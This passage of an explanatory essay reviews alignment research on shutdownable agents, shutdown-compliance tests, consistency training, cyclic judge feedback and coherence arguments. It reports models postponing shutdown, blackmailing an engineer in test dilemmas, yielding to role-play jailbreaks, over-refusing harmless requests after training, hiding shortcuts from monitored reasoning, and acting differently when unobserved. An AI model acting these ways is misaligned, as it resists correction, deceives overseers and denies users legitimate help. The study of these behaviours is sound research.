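Nobody has reported testing DReST on an agent doing long, realistic work. The experiments cover small grids and multiple-choice questions, and the researchers plan to move on to tasks that involve using a computer. They also haven't shown that POST is easier to instill than good goals. Thornley expects it to be, because the length of a run is easy to measure and the rule is simple. If POST is just as hard to instill, it will tend to fail in the same agents as the safeguards it is meant to back up.

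The gap in the agent's preferences must also survive later training. The ordinary agents in the grid experiments learned to favor one run length without anyone intending it. Further training that rewards longer runs could likewise make a neutral agent prefer them, even if the agent has no reason to change its preferences.

An agent might also build other agents that aren't neutral. A reply posted with *Towards shutdownable agents* concedes that POST doesn't rule this out, but argues that exact copies of the agent would also be neutral and that the agent wouldn't give anything up to hide what it was building.

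People often shut an agent down by asking it to stop, so the shutdown depends on the agent carrying out the request. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted such requests into records of computer tasks and ran 63,000 tests on seven current models, with a tool available for checking whether a request was genuine. The models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest failure rate of any single model, at 11.7%.

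Some of these failures look like the problem Thornley describes. Kimi K3 confirmed that a request was genuine, then postponed its shutdown because it had not yet submitted a finished repair. Other failures have a different cause. In the set with the most failures, the most common stated reason was that the request looked suspicious, and an agent with no preference about its shutdown date could have the same doubt. When Biyani and colleagues removed the checking tool and hid fake requests in the files that models were reading, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in response to 26 of the 32 fake requests.

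POST is meant to keep an agent from influencing when the shutdown signal arrives. Developers would still have to train the agent to recognize a genuine signal and act on it.

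## Training models to be consistent: what it repairs and what it may cause

Thornley and colleagues train agents to vary one of their choices, but developers more often want a model that gives the same answer whenever the question is really the same. One way to get this is consistency training, which teaches a model to ignore changes to a prompt that shouldn't affect its answer.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, used it against two faults. A sycophantic model picks a wrong answer because the user said they liked it. A jailbroken model refuses a harmful request when a user makes it plainly, but goes along when the user wraps it in something else, such as a role-playing game. In both cases the model already responds well to the plain prompt, so it can supply its own training examples:

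1. Ask the model a plain question, such as what 2 + 2 is, and record its answer.
2. Add a distraction to the question, such as a remark that the user likes the answer 5.
3. Train the model to give its recorded answer to the altered question.

For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues kept only the cases where the model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one. Without this filter, a model that answered a harmful request when asked plainly would have learned to answer disguised versions of it too. They warn that the method can make a model consistently unsafe.

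They also tried training the model to match its internal activity instead of its answers, so that it would process the end of the altered prompt as it would the end of the plain one. The table shows the results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Test | Before training | After matching answers | After matching internal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resists a wrong suggestion from the user | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |
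| Answers disguised harmful requests | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |
| Answers harmless requests that look harmful | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |

Gemini was already fairly resistant to suggestion. The open model Gemma 3 27B had more room to improve, and either version of the training raised its resistance from 68% to about 80% without lowering its score on a general knowledge test.

Training the model to match answers nearly eliminated one set of jailbreaks, but the trained model also refused about a quarter of the harmless requests in the last row. Those requests all resemble harmful ones, so ordinary users would encounter such refusals much less often. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding similar requests to the training data would fix the problem, but they didn't try it.

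Consistency training works even if no one knows why the model wavered. A sycophantic model might have a goal of pleasing the user that competes with its goal of being right, or it might treat the user's opinion as evidence. The training examples are the same in both cases, so researchers can't tell from a successful result which explanation was correct.

A model can answer the same way across different wordings and still have incoherent preferences. Its choices could form the same cycle in every wording anyone tried, and consistency training would then have nothing to correct. The training could in principle remove cycles that come from a habit of picking the first option, by treating the reversed order as the altered prompt. But neither order is the unaltered one, so the developers would have to decide which answer to keep. The method needs a version of the question that the model already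 answers well. DeepSeek-R1 14B's conflicting rankings of Denver's population provide no such version, so someone would have to look the number up.

### How far the training carries over

A model that has learned to ignore one kind of distraction may still respond to another. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts.

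*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of training on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. The tests were fictional dilemmas in which the model could reach its goal by doing something plainly wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut it down.

| Training | Rate of harmful choices |
|---|---|
| None of the kinds below | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 15% |
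| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 3% |
| A larger set of those examples | about 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising people about their own dilemmas | about 1% |

The advice examples looked least like the test, since the AI was only talking to a person who faced the dilemma. They contained about 1/28 as much text as the large set of test-like examples but worked as well, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit of its behavior. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate of harmful choices went back up to 19%.

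Training directly on test-like dilemmas improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. The same could happen with a test for cycles. If developers train a model on the pairs of options in their questionnaire, a low count of cycles there is no longer strong evidence about its other choices. To assess those choices, they would need to hold back questions of a different kind, not just a random share of the same ones.

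What a model learns from an example also depends on its earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about how the models should behave, then gave both the same alignment training. The two models could learn different values. A set of consistent choices may likewise fit several rankings of the options, and a model's earlier training can affect which ranking it learns.

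In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten faults, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not trained for, in audits over several turns of conversation, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen, Wen and Kirchner limit their conclusion to faults that, like these, people can already measure well.

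### When the feedback goes in a circle

Consistency training takes its target from the model's own answers. Developers often get the target from a judge instead, usually a person or another language model, who picks the better of two responses. In the standard method, developers use these comparisons to score every response, then train the model to produce high-scoring ones. If the judge's preferences form a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, no scores can fit them all, and the model has no best response to learn.

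Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Blackwell*, found that a language-model judge often produced such cycles when it compared enough responses to the same prompt. They name two causes. The judge may be inconsistent on a single criterion, or it may be combining several criteria into one verdict, as Mr. S. did with rank and pay. Asking the judge about each checklist item separately made cycles less common but did not eliminate them.

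One solution is to look for the best mixture of responses instead of a single best response, as a player does in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose the judge prefers A to B 80% of the time, B to C 70% of the time, and C to A 60% of the time. The table shows how often the model beats a rival that always gives one fixed response, counting identical responses as a win half the time.

| The model gives | Against A | Against B | Against C |
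|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Always B | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| Always C | 60% | 30% | 50% |
| A a third of the time, B a sixth, C half | 50% | 50% | 50% |

When a judge's preferences cycle so that every fixed response loses to some other response, there is always a random mixture of responses that no alternative beats on average, called a von Neumann winner. A model trained toward this mixture would answer the same prompt differently from run to run, which an observer could easily mistake for wavering.

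This fails when there are several criteria and the model has to do well on whichever is worst for it. Suppose one response is long and accurate and another is short and less accurate, so the first always wins on accuracy and the second always wins on brevity. If the rival chooses first, the model can copy its response and score 50% on both criteria. But if the rival chooses second, the model can do no better than give each response half the time. The rival then gives the long response, the judge looks at accuracy, and the model scores only 25%.

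With a single criterion, it doesn't matter who goes first. Earlier methods for cyclic feedback relied on this to train a model by having it compete against itself, so they don't extend directly to checklists.

Zhang and colleagues define a target that still exists in this case, which they call the Maximum Entropy Blackwell Winner. It is the policy π that makes the following quantity as large as possible, averaged over prompts:

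min<sub>k, π′</sub> [ P<sub>k</sub>(π ≻ π′) + β × D(π′, π<sub>ref</sub>) ].

Here P<sub>k</sub>(π ≻ π′) is the probability that the judge prefers the model's response to the rival's on criterion k. D measures how far the rival π′ has moved from a fixed reference model, and β sets how much that distance matters. The rival and criterion are chosen to make the total as small as possible, so a rival gains little by moving far from the reference model. The model should therefore do as well as possible on its worst criterion against rivals that resemble the reference model.

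Limiting the rival in this way also makes the target practical to compute, because the strongest rival has a formula. This rival is the reference model with extra weight on the responses that the current model tends to lose to, so nobody has to train a second model. The training program, PROSPER, samples responses from the current and reference models, finds the criterion on which the current model does worst for each prompt, and shifts the model toward responses that do better on that criterion.

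Zhang and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters this way. The judge preferred its responses to the original model's about three quarters of the time, and to those of a model trained on weighted sums of checklist scores about two thirds of the time. On Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark scored by a different judge, this training raised the model's score from 42.4 to 49.2, while training on one overall verdict raised it to 44.2. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, the two versions scored 55.4 and 55.3, so judging each criterion separately doesn't always help.

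These scores measure how good the responses are. They don't show whether the trained model's own preferences contain cycles, and the judge is as inconsistent as before. PROSPER trains on conflicting feedback without first resolving the conflict. If the judge's contradictions come from factual errors, a better judge would be the more direct remedy.

### Would capable agents become coherent anyway?

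Some writers expect agents to become coherent even if nobody trains them for it. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a system able to improve itself would try to remove conflicts among its preferences, because they waste its resources. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, has argued that any process strong enough to produce a very capable agent will tend to eliminate behavior that plainly defeats the agent's aims. The agent would then appear, to a less capable observer, to maximize expected utility.

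Thornley's objection to "coherence theorems" means that no theorem guarantees this, but there could still be pressure in that direction. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a page written mainly by Grace, lists roughly what it would take for such pressure to change an agent:

- The agent can detect that its preferences conflict.
- It stands to lose enough to make the problem worth its attention.
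- It treats the loss as a reason to change.
- It is able to alter its own preferences.

GPT-OSS 20B, which had circular preferences when choosing among an athlete, an executive and an old woman, probably meets none of these conditions in normal use. A conversation will rarely include all three comparisons, nobody penalizes the model for its inconsistency, and it can't retrain itself. Any pressure to become consistent would have to come from its developers. AI Impacts points out that developers mainly want a model's preferences to match their own, and it isn't clear that coherence gives them a further reason to change the model.

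The third condition is not obviously met. The trader that pays three cents to get A back can compare its position with where it started and see that it has lost money. But it could also reason that each of its three swaps was an improvement, so losing the money must have been good. Grace raises this possibility, which leaves open whether an incoherent agent has any reason of its own to reform.

If the cycle comes from a majority vote among three goals, the trader has a good reason to stop circling. Each swap is worse for one goal, but ending up with A and three cents less is worse for all three than keeping A. If there are no separate goals behind its choices, the trader would need some other reason to trust the direct comparison over the chain of swaps.

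Even a trader with a reason to make its preferences consistent may have no reason to choose one way of doing so over another. It can break the cycle by reversing any one of its three preferences, and its choice determines whether A, B or C becomes its favorite.

Rohin Shah, who also worked on the consistency-training experiments, makes a different objection. Even if agents become coherent, they won't necessarily pursue goals in the ordinary sense, since the creature that twitches on the ground can also count as coherent.

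Grace accepts the logic but expects something different in practice. An agent might be indifferent about trading ten blue balls for a red one, and equally indifferent about trading fifteen. If it becomes coherent, it is more likely to settle on about twelve than to develop an unrelated desire, such as riding a dolphin. It would want much the same things as before and waste less in getting them. Grace compares an incoherent agent to a company whose three chief executives take turns, so that it tries to expand into textiles one week and cuts everything outside its main business the next. Such a company gets more done once it settles on any one plan.

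Shah is right that coherence doesn't imply goals. Grace's argument seems more useful for predicting what trained systems will do, because developers usually train them on ordinary objectives such as points or clicks, and few of these systems would start out resembling the twitching creature. But Grace offers the argument only as a plausible hypothesis, and allows that the pressure may be too weak to matter in many cases. The lower rate of cycles in larger models fits the hypothesis, but doesn't show that those models reformed themselves.

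### When more coherence is dangerous

If Grace is right, making an agent more coherent makes it better at achieving its goals, which is good only if those goals are good. Suppose an agent that looks after a company's files has picked up tendencies both to copy customer records to an outside server and to delete such copies. Over ten nights, it copies a batch on six nights and deletes one on four, leaving two batches outside the company. Training the agent to be consistent could strengthen either tendency, so after another ten nights there might be ten more batches outside, or none.

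The incoherent agent wastes almost all its effort, which in this case protects the customers. It is also hard to test. Someone who checks on it for one night has a 40% chance of seeing it delete a copy, and might conclude that it is careful with private data. One night would be enough to expose the agent that always copies. A consistent agent's future behavior is easier to predict from a test.

That advantage depends on the agent behaving the same way whether or not it believes it is being watched. An agent that copies records only when it believes nobody is watching may still have coherent preferences, and it would look safe after a night of observation. The customers would then be worse off than with the agent that undid its own work.

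The timing of the training therefore matters. Irpan and colleagues' filter is a simple precaution that checks whether a response is good before the training spreads it to new situations. Checking a response to a long task is much harder than recognizing a refusal. Developers also need to decide which kind of consistency they want. An agent can give the same answer to different wordings of a question and still have gaps in its preferences, but training it to rank every pair of outcomes would close the gaps that Thornley's agents need in order to accept shutdown.

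### Hiding a conflict instead of resolving it

Training can also remove the signs of a conflict without resolving it. The best available measurements of this kind of effect come from a different behavior, taking shortcuts to earn a reward.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. Google penalized the model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well. The model could avoid the penalty by not taking shortcuts or by not mentioning them.

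| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the model's reasoning | down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in its solutions | up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was going away. If the number of shortcuts rose as much as their signs did, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, while the number mentioned in the reasoning fell from 89 to 80. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty made the model mention them less often. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

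This is only an analogy, because a model that takes a shortcut isn't dithering and may have no conflict between goals. The two cases are similar in what can be observed during training. If developers penalize a model for announcing an answer and then changing it, the model can avoid the penalty by settling the question or by no longer writing down its changes of mind, and the penalty doesn't favor settling the question.

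Researchers could easily run a similar experiment on oscillation. They could take problems on which a model switches between two answers, penalize the visible switching in one copy of the model, leave another copy alone, and then ask each copy the same questions many times. If the penalized copy stopped switching within each response but still gave one answer in half its runs and the other answer in the rest, the penalty would have hidden the conflict. The test would miss a model that had learned to give the wrong answer every time, which could result from continued training on the triangle problem's bad label. To catch that, researchers would need to check the answers or examine the model's internal activity.

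Irpan and colleagues' experiments give another reason to examine a model's internal activity as well as its answers. When they trained a small Gemma model to give matching answers to plain and altered prompts, its answers became more alike, but its internal activity on the two kinds of prompt became less alike. The model may need to recognize a distraction in order to ignore it, so this difference doesn't mean that it was hiding anything.

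A model's written reasoning may also become less informative even if nobody penalizes it. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team at Anthropic is therefore working more on tools that read a model's internal activity directly. A model that can solve a problem without writing anything down might also be able to waver over it with no sign of this in its text.
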